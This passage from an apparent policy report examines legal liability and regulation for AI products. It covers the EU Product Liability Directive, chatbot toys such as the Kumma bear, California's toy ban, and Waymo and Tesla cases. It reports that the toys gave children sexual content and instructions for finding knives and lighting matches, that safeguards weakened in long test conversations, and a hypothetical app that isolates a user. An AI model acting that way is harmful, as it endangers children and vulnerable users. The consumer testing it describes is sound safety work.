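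An EU claimant could show a court that OpenAI made GPT-4o less sycophantic, but would need other evidence too, because a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

### Which harm counts

The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. It covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything the owner uses only for work. It also covers the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. If a faulty app deletes someone's family photographs, the manufacturer has to pay to restore them, but owes nothing if the owner can recover them from a backup for free.

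Only natural persons can claim for their own losses, so a company whose systems fail must rely on other law. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. Each member state decides whether to compensate pain and suffering and how to calculate the sum. The law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that no state may cap the total and that the directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage.

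### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing. It can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form, which may mean compiling a new document. This is narrower than American discovery, but it is a big change in countries where claimants have had little access to a company's files. The Belgian government, for instance, has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond Belgium's existing rules.

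In five situations the court must presume part of the claimant's case:

| What has happened | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | A developer withholds its safety tests |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | An AI system lacks the activity log that the law requires |
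| The product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use | Defect | A robot lawnmower drives out of the garden and hits a cyclist |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | A diabetes app miscalculates doses and its user takes too much insulin |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | The claimant would have to explain a model's inner workings |

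The defendant can rebut every one of these presumptions.

A breach of the EU AI Act can support the presumption about safety rules. That will help few claimants at first, because the EU has postponed many duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026).

The presumption for excessive difficulty matters most for AI. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Tests showing that a chatbot often encourages self-harm may well be enough for a court to presume a defect. The company could then try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that its safeguards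 worked in the affected user's conversations.

Swedish and Finnish drafts of this rule omitted the word "excessive", according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). This could make it easier for claimants there to use the presumption. The Directive is supposed to stop states from being stricter or more lenient than its text, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the change is allowed.

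A victim has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of someone liable. The right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product.

### Whom to sue when the manufacturer is abroad

A foreign manufacturer remains liable. The Directive adds other people whom the victim can sue, in this order:

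1. *The importer*, meaning whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market.
2. *The authorised representative*, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. The victim can sue the representative as well as the importer.
3. *The fulfilment provider*, a firm that performs at least two of four services: storing, packing, addressing and dispatching goods. It is liable only if the EU has neither an importer nor a representative for the product.
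4. *The distributor*, such as a shop, if the victim cannot identify any of the above, or a manufacturer, in the EU. The victim asks the distributor to name one, or to name the distributor that supplied it. If it fails to do so within a month, it is liable itself.
5. *The online platform*, on the same terms as a distributor, but only if it presents the sale so that an average consumer would think the platform itself, or a trader under its control, was the supplier.

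Where several parties are liable for the same damage, the victim may collect full compensation from any one of them. The liable parties can then dispute among themselves who should bear the cost.

This chain suits a talking toy from China, which somebody has to ship, store and deliver, better than it suits software. If a Californian developer serves European users from its own website, it places the software on the EU market itself, so there is no separate importer. There may be no representative either, although the EU AI Act requires some foreign developers to appoint one. A company that hosts the software on its servers is hardly storing or dispatching goods, so it does not fit the definition of a fulfilment provider.

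An app store might count as a distributor or a platform. If so, it would not appear to escape liability by naming the Californian developer, because the person it names must be either established in the EU or another distributor. Stores would then have a reason to require foreign developers to have someone in the EU who can be held liable. But a store that merely connects buyers and sellers can argue that each app's page shows the developer's name, so an average consumer would not think the store had supplied the app.

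The chain therefore works best against large developers that have set up European companies. OpenAI, for example, contracts with European users through an Irish company, which a court could well treat as an importer or distributor. The chain is least useful against small foreign developers that sell only through their own websites, and they are also the least likely to have assets in Europe. The Directive allows, but does not require, member states to compensate victims who cannot recover damages from any company.

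### An injured user in Lyon

Suppose a French company launches a companion app in 2027, after France has transposed the Directive. The app runs on a model that an American developer supplies over the internet. A student in Lyon talks to the app every night for months. It discourages him from seeing his friends, and he develops severe depression.

The French company is the easiest defendant. As the app's manufacturer, it is liable even if the fault lies in the American model, because it chose to build that model into its product. The student can also sue the American developer, as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the developer's EU representative, if there is one.

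Unlike the French company, the developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the app or from the app maker's instructions. Suppose the French company had written a hidden instruction telling the model to keep users talking for as long as possible. The developer could argue that this instruction caused the defect, and the French company could reply that a safer model would have refused to follow it.

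To prove damage, the student needs a medical diagnosis, since distress alone is not enough. He can then claim for therapy and lost earnings, and for his suffering as far as French law allows. To prove the defect, he would ask for the app's safety tests, its instructions to the model and complaints from other users. The French company may not have the model's training records, and the Directive's disclosure duty applies to defendants but does not cover requests to third parties, so he has good reason to sue the model's developer as well.

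Causation will probably be the hardest part to prove. The companies may say that he was already ill, or that lonely people are more likely both to use such an app and to become depressed. With few similar cases, he may struggle to show that depression is typical of this defect. He would probably have to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases, using his medical history and the conversation logs to show that the app was a likely cause. If a classmate's bullying also contributed, the companies would not owe him any less.

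If he wins, he can collect from the French company's assets in France without going to a foreign court. If the company is insolvent and the court has also found the developer liable, he can demand the whole sum from the developer. He might be able to seize money in France that other customers owe the developer. Otherwise he has to ask an American court to recognise the judgment. The Directive's presumptions should not prevent recognition, because the developer had the chance to rebut them, but the developer could still contest the French court's jurisdiction.

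### Free and open-source software

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who writes a speech-recognition program and posts it on a public repository is not liable if it fails. But a company that builds the program into a medical device it sells is liable for defects in the volunteer's code, so a victim can still sue the business that earned money from the product.

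If the student's app had used a free model from a university research group, he could probably have sued only the French company. He would then have had no one else to sue if it went bankrupt.

The directive is less clear about how the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software applies to open-weight models that companies release. The recitals describe open-source software as code that anyone may run, study, change and redistribute, but some open-weight licences restrict what users may do. The recitals also treat free software as commercial if the supplier takes personal data in exchange for it, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services could have trouble claiming the exclusion, but the text does not settle this.

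Someone who substantially modifies a model and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. But a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and posts the result for free may fall outside the Directive. If that version injures someone, there may be no one liable under the Directive.

### The AI Liability Directive that the EU withdrew

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new product rules in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have helped people harmed by how an organisation used an AI system, even if the system had no defect. Unlike the product rules, it could also have helped with any harm that national law already compensated, such as discrimination.

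If a bank had carelessly fed outdated records into a good credit-scoring system, and the system had then turned down a customer, the customer would still have had to prove that the bank was at fault and that the refusal caused a loss. But if the bank's carelessness had probably influenced the score, the court could have presumed that it did. For high-risk systems, courts could also have ordered developers and users to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused.

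The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025. The bank's customer now depends on national law, which differs between member states. The student in Lyon loses little, because the product rules already give him similar help without requiring him to prove fault.

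### England and China

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a statement on how English law deals with harm from AI. The statement does not bind the courts. The group concluded that England needs no special regime for AI, as Clyde & Co explain. Contracts will settle most disputes between businesses. Where no contract covers the harm, the victim will mainly have to sue for negligence, as when a patient suffers because a doctor relied on an AI system's wrong diagnosis.

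England has strict product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers a smart fridge with AI inside but probably not standalone software such as a chatbot on a website. If the student lived in Manchester, he would therefore have to prove negligence without the help of the Directive's presumptions, for example by showing that the app's maker had tested too little or left out an obvious safeguard. He might eventually have those presumptions in Belfast, because Northern Ireland is due to implement the Directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Faegre Drinker found no significant progress there by June 2026.

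China also has strict liability for defective products, but a Hangzhou court reportedly treated a chatbot as a service in a case about a false answer. If other Chinese courts agree, users in China will have to prove that the company was at fault, much as in England. A developer could then face strict liability for an app in France and a negligence standard for the same app in England or China.

### Too costly or too narrow?

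Businesses object mainly to the cost and the uncertainty. Jones Day expects more lawsuits, since the Directive makes claims easier to prove and EU law lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers at once. It says insurers are already factoring the greater risk into their premiums. Some fear that the presumptions will in effect make companies prove that their products are safe, and that disclosure will expose their trade secrets. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission to explain vague terms such as those that trigger the presumptions.

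The complaint about vagueness is fair, because courts in Helsinki and Madrid could interpret "excessive difficulties" differently, and a company cannot easily price a risk that depends on the interpretation. A claimant in a difficult case must still show that a defect is likely, so the fear that companies will have to prove their products safe goes too far. It is too early to know how much the new rules will cost. The Commission must evaluate them by 9 December 2030, including whether companies can get insurance.

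Consumer groups have welcomed the change, and the European federation BEUC lists the revised law among its achievements in *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*. But claimants can object that the Directive leaves out much of the harm that AI is likely to do, such as discrimination by a hiring system or a leak of private conversations. Under the Directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable if a defect injures someone, but not if the agent merely loses the customer's savings. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the American bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent.

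## AI toys and the law of unsafe consumer products

Product-safety law, unlike the Product Liability Directive, can apply before anyone is harmed. Toys that contain chatbots are a good test of this law because part of the product is a physical object and part is a model on a remote server.

The best-documented case is Kumma, a $99 teddy bear. A factory in China makes it and the Singapore company FoloToy markets it, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. In 2025 the bear ran by default on GPT-4o, a model from the California company OpenAI.

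### How a consumer group tested the bear

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) covers four AI toys bought by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. One could not stay connected to the internet, so the researchers fully tested only three: Kumma, a stuffed rocket called Grok (unrelated to the chatbot) and a small robot called Miko 3. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. They kept some exchanges brief and extended others to between ten minutes and an hour, because a chatbot's safeguards often weaken in longer conversations.

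In brief exchanges about sex, drugs and violence, the toys mostly changed the subject or told the child to ask an adult. But Kumma explained where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In long conversations, it described sexual practices in detail and brought up some that the researcher had not mentioned. The other two toys did better, though Miko 3, with the user's age set to five, suggested looking for matches in a kitchen drawer.

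Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. That answer came from a model made by the French company Mistral, which the researchers had switched to on a web page where the bear's owner can choose between models. OpenAI therefore could not have prevented the answer by cutting off FoloToy's access to OpenAI's models.

Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask some of the adult testers' questions. But a five-year-old might well ask others, such as where the matches are.

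### Less than two weeks off sale

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later for breaking its policies, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica article. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), published on 20 November, says the suspension happened "earlier this week", which would put it a few days later than Ars Technica does. Either way, OpenAI acted within a week. FoloToy also stopped selling all its toys.

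MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reports that FoloToy said on 25 November it had begun selling its toys again after "a full week" of review. The Kumma bear still cost $99. FoloToy's website said the bear now used Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. But Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the models owners could select, so OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy had apparently ended. OpenAI did not disclose the terms.

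No public authority is known to have ordered any of this. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes the pause as a choice and "not a regulatory requirement". Nobody outside the company had to approve the bear's return, but PIRG retested it in December and found that it behaved better. In PIRG's next annual tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

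A consumer group and a model supplier got a company to make its toy bear safer within weeks, while the families suing OpenAI have waited more than a year for a ruling on whether ChatGPT is defective. But bad publicity does not always make a toy safer. Alilo, which sells a plastic bunny for children as young as three, promised a thorough review after the bunny gave PIRG sexually explicit answers in 2025, but PIRG got such answers from it again in 2026. A stuffed panda from another company, GoLabs, gave the testers a ten-point list of places to find knives.

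### Enforcement through a supplier's terms of use

Futurism's *Bear Market* reports that OpenAI's policies forbid customers to use its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18". OpenAI can cut off a company's access to its model for breaking these policies, without holding a hearing or showing that a child was harmed. It can do this wherever the toymaker is based, because every toy that uses the model depends on OpenAI's servers. Few regulators could act as fast against a foreign company.

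The weakness is that suppliers do little to vet developers in advance. PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five of them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, and only Anthropic asked what the product was and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes.

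The terms are also inconsistent. OpenAI told PIRG that children under 13 may not use its models, yet it lets toymakers build on them for much younger children. Google forbids developers to use its Gemini models in products for under-18s, but some toys use them anyway, according to Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

A supplier also earns money from the toymakers it is supposed to police, and it can restore a customer's access without telling the public why. A toymaker that loses one supplier can move to another, as FoloToy seems to have done with Coze, or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

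### What an EU authority could do

Suppose FoloToy wants to sell Kumma in Germany. The EU's 2009 toy safety directive concentrates on hazards such as choking, fire and toxic chemicals. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, covers risks that such specialised laws leave out and allows companies to sell only safe products. When judging safety, authorities must consider a product's ability to learn and change where relevant, and the regulation's preamble mentions the risk that connected products pose to children's mental health. An authority could therefore argue that a bear that talks to small children about sex is unsafe. This would be a fairly new use of the law, and FoloToy could challenge it in court.

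The authority would also have someone in the EU to deal with. A business may place a toy on the EU market only if a person or company established in the EU takes on certain safety duties for it. This can be the manufacturer or one of the importers, representatives and fulfilment firms that victims can also sue under the Product Liability Directive. The responsible person keeps safety documents available, warns authorities about risks and helps to remove those risks. A 2019 regulation on market surveillance introduced this rule for toys and some other goods, and the General Product Safety Regulation extended it to most consumer products.

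If Kumma turned out to be dangerous, the authorities would have several powers:

- Inspectors can buy a bear under a false identity, test it and demand technical documents, including access to software embedded in it.
- They can order the companies responsible to fix the bear, stop selling it or recall it. In a recall, the company must normally offer buyers a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.
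- They can order an online marketplace to remove the listing, which it must do within two working days.
- They can send an alert through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system, so that other member states can look for the same bear.
- Customs officers can hold a shipment that looks unsafe or lacks the required papers. They must release it if the safety authority does not ask them within four working days to keep holding it.

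The power to inspect embedded software may not help much, because Kumma's model runs on a server elsewhere. Inspectors might have to test the toy as PIRG did, by talking to it for an hour. Checking for a responsible person is much easier. That person's name and address must appear on the toy, its packaging, the parcel or an accompanying document, so customs officers can stop a toy that lacks them without examining its model.

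A new Toy Safety Regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but companies do not have to follow most of it until 1 August 2030. It expressly protects children's mental health. Before selling a toy, the manufacturer will have to assess the risks, including those from digital features, and create a digital product passport that customs can check. As a regulation, it will apply directly, without the delays in national law that have held up the Product Liability Directive. Until 2030, an authority that objects to what a toy says will mostly have to rely on the more general rules.

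Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a toy that urged children to play with matches, but it would be harder to apply to a toy that merely answered a question about matches.

### The American commission that does not regulate speech

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most toys. A company must report any defect it learns of that could create a substantial risk of injury. The commission then usually negotiates a recall, and Murray and colleagues say virtually all recalls are voluntary. If the company refuses, the commission can order it to stop selling the product and offer a repair, replacement or refund, but only after a formal hearing. The commission can also warn the public when the seller will not cooperate.

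None of this is likely to help against what a toy says. Acting chairman Peter Feldman told the toy industry that the commission was "not a content regulator" and had always dealt with physical injury. According to CPSC's *Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission Delivers Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, he also excluded physical harm unless a product's "physical characteristics or operation" caused it. The commission can act if Kumma's battery overheats and burns a child, but on Feldman's reading it probably can't if a child gets burned after following the bear's instructions for lighting a match. A lawyer could argue, though, that talking is part of the bear's "operation".

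A future chairman might accept that argument, since the burn is a physical injury and the toy contributed to it. Purely psychological harm would be harder to include. The statute defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, and Feldman thinks going further might exceed the powers Congress has granted.

The statute covers "articles" sold to consumers and the components of those articles. Faulty software inside a toy can make the toy defective, but a chatbot on a website is probably not an article.

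Three senators urged the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to protect children from AI toys in a letter reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*. The commission was poorly placed to take on new work. It regained a quorum only on 8 September 2026, according to the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). In Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*, former staff said they feared cuts had left the commission weaker than ever.

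The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces the children's privacy law, does not need to show a physical injury. In March 2026, two other senators asked it to investigate whether Mattel and other toymakers were marketing AI toys deceptively, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

### The bear at the port and the model on the server

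Customs officers can stop a dangerous object no matter who made it. Murray and colleagues report that the CPSC issued 498 violation notices for toys in the first half of 2025 and recommended seizure in nearly two-thirds of the cases. In 89% of the cases where it identified the country of origin, the toys came from China. Many toys still get through. Kumma ships from China, and about four million low-value parcels entered the United States every day in 2025.

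An officer who opened the right parcel would find a stuffed bear with a microphone, a speaker and a battery, but nothing in the box would show what the bear will say. FoloToy can change that from abroad at any time, so a bear that passes a laboratory test may be running on a different model the next day.

Remote control can also make a repair much easier. In an ordinary recall, such as the one in CPSC's *GBYMIUY Recalls Magnetic Stick Figure Toy Sets*, the seller asks buyers to throw the toy away and send a photograph in return for a refund, so buyers who never hear about the recall keep the toy. FoloToy delivered its new safeguards through the cloud, which could improve bears it had already sold without buyers having to return them. Carmakers can now fix some faults in a similar way, with a software update.

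The companies able to make such a change may all be abroad, which makes enforcement difficult. Product-safety law in the EU and the United States does not clearly let an authority order a model's supplier to cut off a toymaker. But an EU authority can ban sales and keep new shipments out until the toymaker changes the software. This gives FoloToy a reason to fix every bear as long as it still wants to sell in Europe, but it would not motivate a seller that has already moved on to another product.

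### California's four-year ban

California went further on 10 September 2026, when its governor signed SB 867, which bans making or selling toys that include a "companion chatbot". The ban covers physical products designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). It starts on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2031. The state senate first passed the bill by 39 votes to 0 and the assembly by 74 to 1. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, wants to use the four years to write safety standards.

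This is a hard legal limit, and a seller cannot escape it by adding safeguards. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects to this, arguing that the ban will deny children useful toys and discourage companies from making safer ones. For example, the Kumma bear used to start inappropriate conversations and now ends them, but both versions are illegal under the ban. Supporters can reply that Alilo also promised improvements, and that nobody yet knows how years of talking to an artificial friend affect a small child.

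The definition leaves toymakers some room to avoid the ban. A companion chatbot must be able to meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several interactions. A company could remove a toy's memory and argue that it is no longer a companion. In PIRG's tests, Miko 3 mostly did not retain one question by the time of the next. A company might also sell a bear with no chatbot and let parents connect one later. Changing the age on the label would be a harder way to avoid the ban, which applies to toys marketed for younger children whatever the listing's age setting. Daily Voice reports that many Amazon listings promoted AI toys for children as young as three while giving an age range of 16 to 18.

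Enforcement depends on private lawsuits. Someone injured by a violation can ask a court to stop it and can claim legal costs plus the greater of actual damages and $1,000 per violation (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 867*, 2026). Retailers asked to be liable only if they knew that a toy broke the law, but the final text does not include that limit, so shops in California have a strong reason to check what they stock.

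A seller in Shenzhen that mails toys directly to families faces less legal risk. Federal customs officers do not enforce state bans, and few parents would pursue a seller in China for $1,000. Online marketplaces are a better target for enforcement. In November 2026 more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent tests show they are safe. Amazon replied that it requires outside sellers to obey the law. If it enforces that policy, Californian buyers should not be able to get these toys through Amazon from January. Campaigners want other states to follow California, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

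## Driverless cars and medical AI, which need permission before use

California bans all chatbot toys, however safe they are, but it lets a company put driverless cars on public roads once the company has convinced the state that they are safe enough. The state can later restrict or withdraw that permission. Similar rules apply to medical devices in most countries. Governments have more experience licensing AI in driving and medicine than in any other field, so these two fields are the best guide to how a licence for frontier models might work.

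### California's two permits

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads. The company tells the DMV which conditions it designed the cars for, including the area, and the DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accidents, injury or death. The company must apply again before expanding into a new area. The Commission then decides whether the company may charge passengers. It requires insurance and a passenger safety plan, which must explain, for example, how a rider can reach the company during a trip.

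The DMV updated its rules in April 2026. Under the new rules, which the state is phasing in, a company must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to open a service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Ordinary cars must cover 50,000 miles at each stage. The company must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

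The rules also let the DMV limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. These options make the permit more useful, because a regulator that can only shut a company down may hesitate to act at all. The DMV can also suspend permits, as it did in October 2023, three weeks after a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business the following year.

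### Six days from incident to ban

On 5 November 2026, three robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove into a part of Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

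The DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident. It announced the ban on 17 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said there had been no collision and no injuries in the construction zone. A court could have done little at that point, since a person with no injury has no claim for damages.

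The DMV banned Waymo from California freeways because its cars kept entering construction zones even after the company had taken corrective measures over similar incidents in May. To return to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The DMV has set no date for a decision. Waymo can still offer rides on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million a week.

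The DMV's authority ends at the state line, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance. It was probably also thinking of its legal position, because if one of its cars had hit a road worker in Phoenix a week later, the worker's lawyer would have shown the jury California's finding. The pause outside California is voluntary, so Waymo can end it whenever it likes.

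California would have had the same power over a foreign company. A robotaxi operating in California has to use the state's roads, so the DMV could have kept a Chinese company's cars off the freeway without help from a Chinese court.

### When the recall is a software update

Recalls follow a separate, federal procedure. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and fix it free of charge. Waymo owns all its cars and updates their software remotely, so it has no buyers to contact and can fix the cars before a recall formally begins.

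Waymo describes one example in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). After a software release in August 2025, some cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its red lights were still flashing, because the software had calculated that the cars were in the bus's way. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, about two weeks after the last car was updated, the company's safety board decided to conduct a recall.

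In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed, because most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had deployed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo's fixes for the construction-zone problem also fell short. After six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, wrote new software and installed it on every driverless car by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, but press reports date the return to late July. Between 1 October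 and 9 November, Waymo recorded 11 more incidents in closed lanes, three of them after the incidents that had alarmed the DMV.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which something had briefly blocked a car's view of an officer. Waymo had finished the update to address this on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a fix and had stopped its cars from using freeways in the meantime.

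That interim remedy is a hard limit on a capability. Waymo could impose it on thousands of cars at once because it controls their software, and an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers has similar control. But this kind of limit is easier to apply to a car, which can identify a freeway from a map. A chatbot would have far more trouble telling a poisoner's chemistry question from a student's, so its developer may be unable to switch off a dangerous capability without losing useful ones.

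### A verdict six years after the crash

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, which means the person at the wheel is still responsible for driving, so it did not need a driverless permit. American carmakers can sell such systems without asking a regulator first. People injured in crashes involving Autopilot have to rely on liability law.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*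 (2026), a Chinese news report.

The jury found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. It did so even though McGee had plainly been careless, so a driver's mistake does not automatically protect the company whose system he was relying on. The $43 million covers only Tesla's share of the victims' losses. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so the victims could not have collected McGee's share from Tesla even if he could not pay it.

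Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court used the $43 million figure, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $129 million. The three states argue that the trial judge ignored a Florida cap and that excessive damages discourage useful inventions. Florida senator Tom Leek also proposed a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. It died in committee in March 2026, but the legislature could take it up again.

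A $243 million verdict gives a carmaker a strong reason to monitor its drivers' attention. But the jury reached it more than six years after the crash, and by then Tesla had rewritten much of the software. The verdict also does not require Tesla to change Autopilot or stop selling it.

### How one country's approval becomes valid in others

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA can test vehicles once they are on sale and order recalls, but it does not approve them beforehand. The standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and none sets a general test of how well software drives. In its reports on recalls involving school buses and construction zones, Waymo left the lines for naming a breached standard blank.

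Europe and Japan use type approval instead. A carmaker submits a sample of a new model or component, an authority tests it, and the carmaker may then sell every copy that matches the sample. Under a United Nations treaty, the 1958 Agreement, approval in one country can open the market in many others:

1. Member countries agree on a technical regulation, for example for headlamps or automatic steering.
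2. An authority in one country tests a product against the regulation and approves it. It also checks that the factory can keep making the product to the same standard.
3. Every other country that applies the regulation must accept the approval without repeating the tests.
4. If one of those countries finds that the products on sale do not match what the authority approved, it notifies the authority, which must make the manufacturer correct them.

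The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and Australia belong to this system, but the United States and China do not. Unlike the Hague Judgments Convention, it makes an administrative decision effective abroad. It can also enforce a limit, because if the authority withdraws its approval, the manufacturer loses the basis for selling in all the other countries too.

New technology fits this approval process less easily. Tesla, for example, asked the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, to approve Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and follows a route through city streets while the driver watches. A UN regulation on driver assistance allowed some of what the system does, but not yet all of it. For the rest, Tesla relied on an exemption in EU law for technologies that existing rules do not provide for. The RDW tested the system for about a year and a half and approved it in April 2026.

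An approval under this exemption is provisional and at first applies only in the country that grants it. Other EU countries may accept it but don't have to. It becomes valid throughout the EU only if the European Commission authorises it after the member states have voted. Countries therefore recognise each other's approvals automatically only where they have already agreed what to test.

Tesla made an earlier version of the system widely available to American customers in late 2022, more than three years before the Dutch approval. Some of that gap reflects Tesla's own timing and improvements to the software. But European drivers still waited longer, and Americans used the system on public roads while it was making more mistakes.

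Type approval also has a weakness that any international scheme for AI would share. The manufacturer chooses which national authority to approach and pays it for the work, so authorities have a reason to be lenient. Volkswagen's diesel cars held valid European approvals even though their software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. In response, the EU gave the Commission power to test cars itself and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

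### Medical law depends on what the maker intends

Suppose two companies sell the same image-recognition program. One advertises it for detecting skin cancer, and the other for organising photographs. Only the first company is selling a medical device, even if the second company's customers also photograph their moles.

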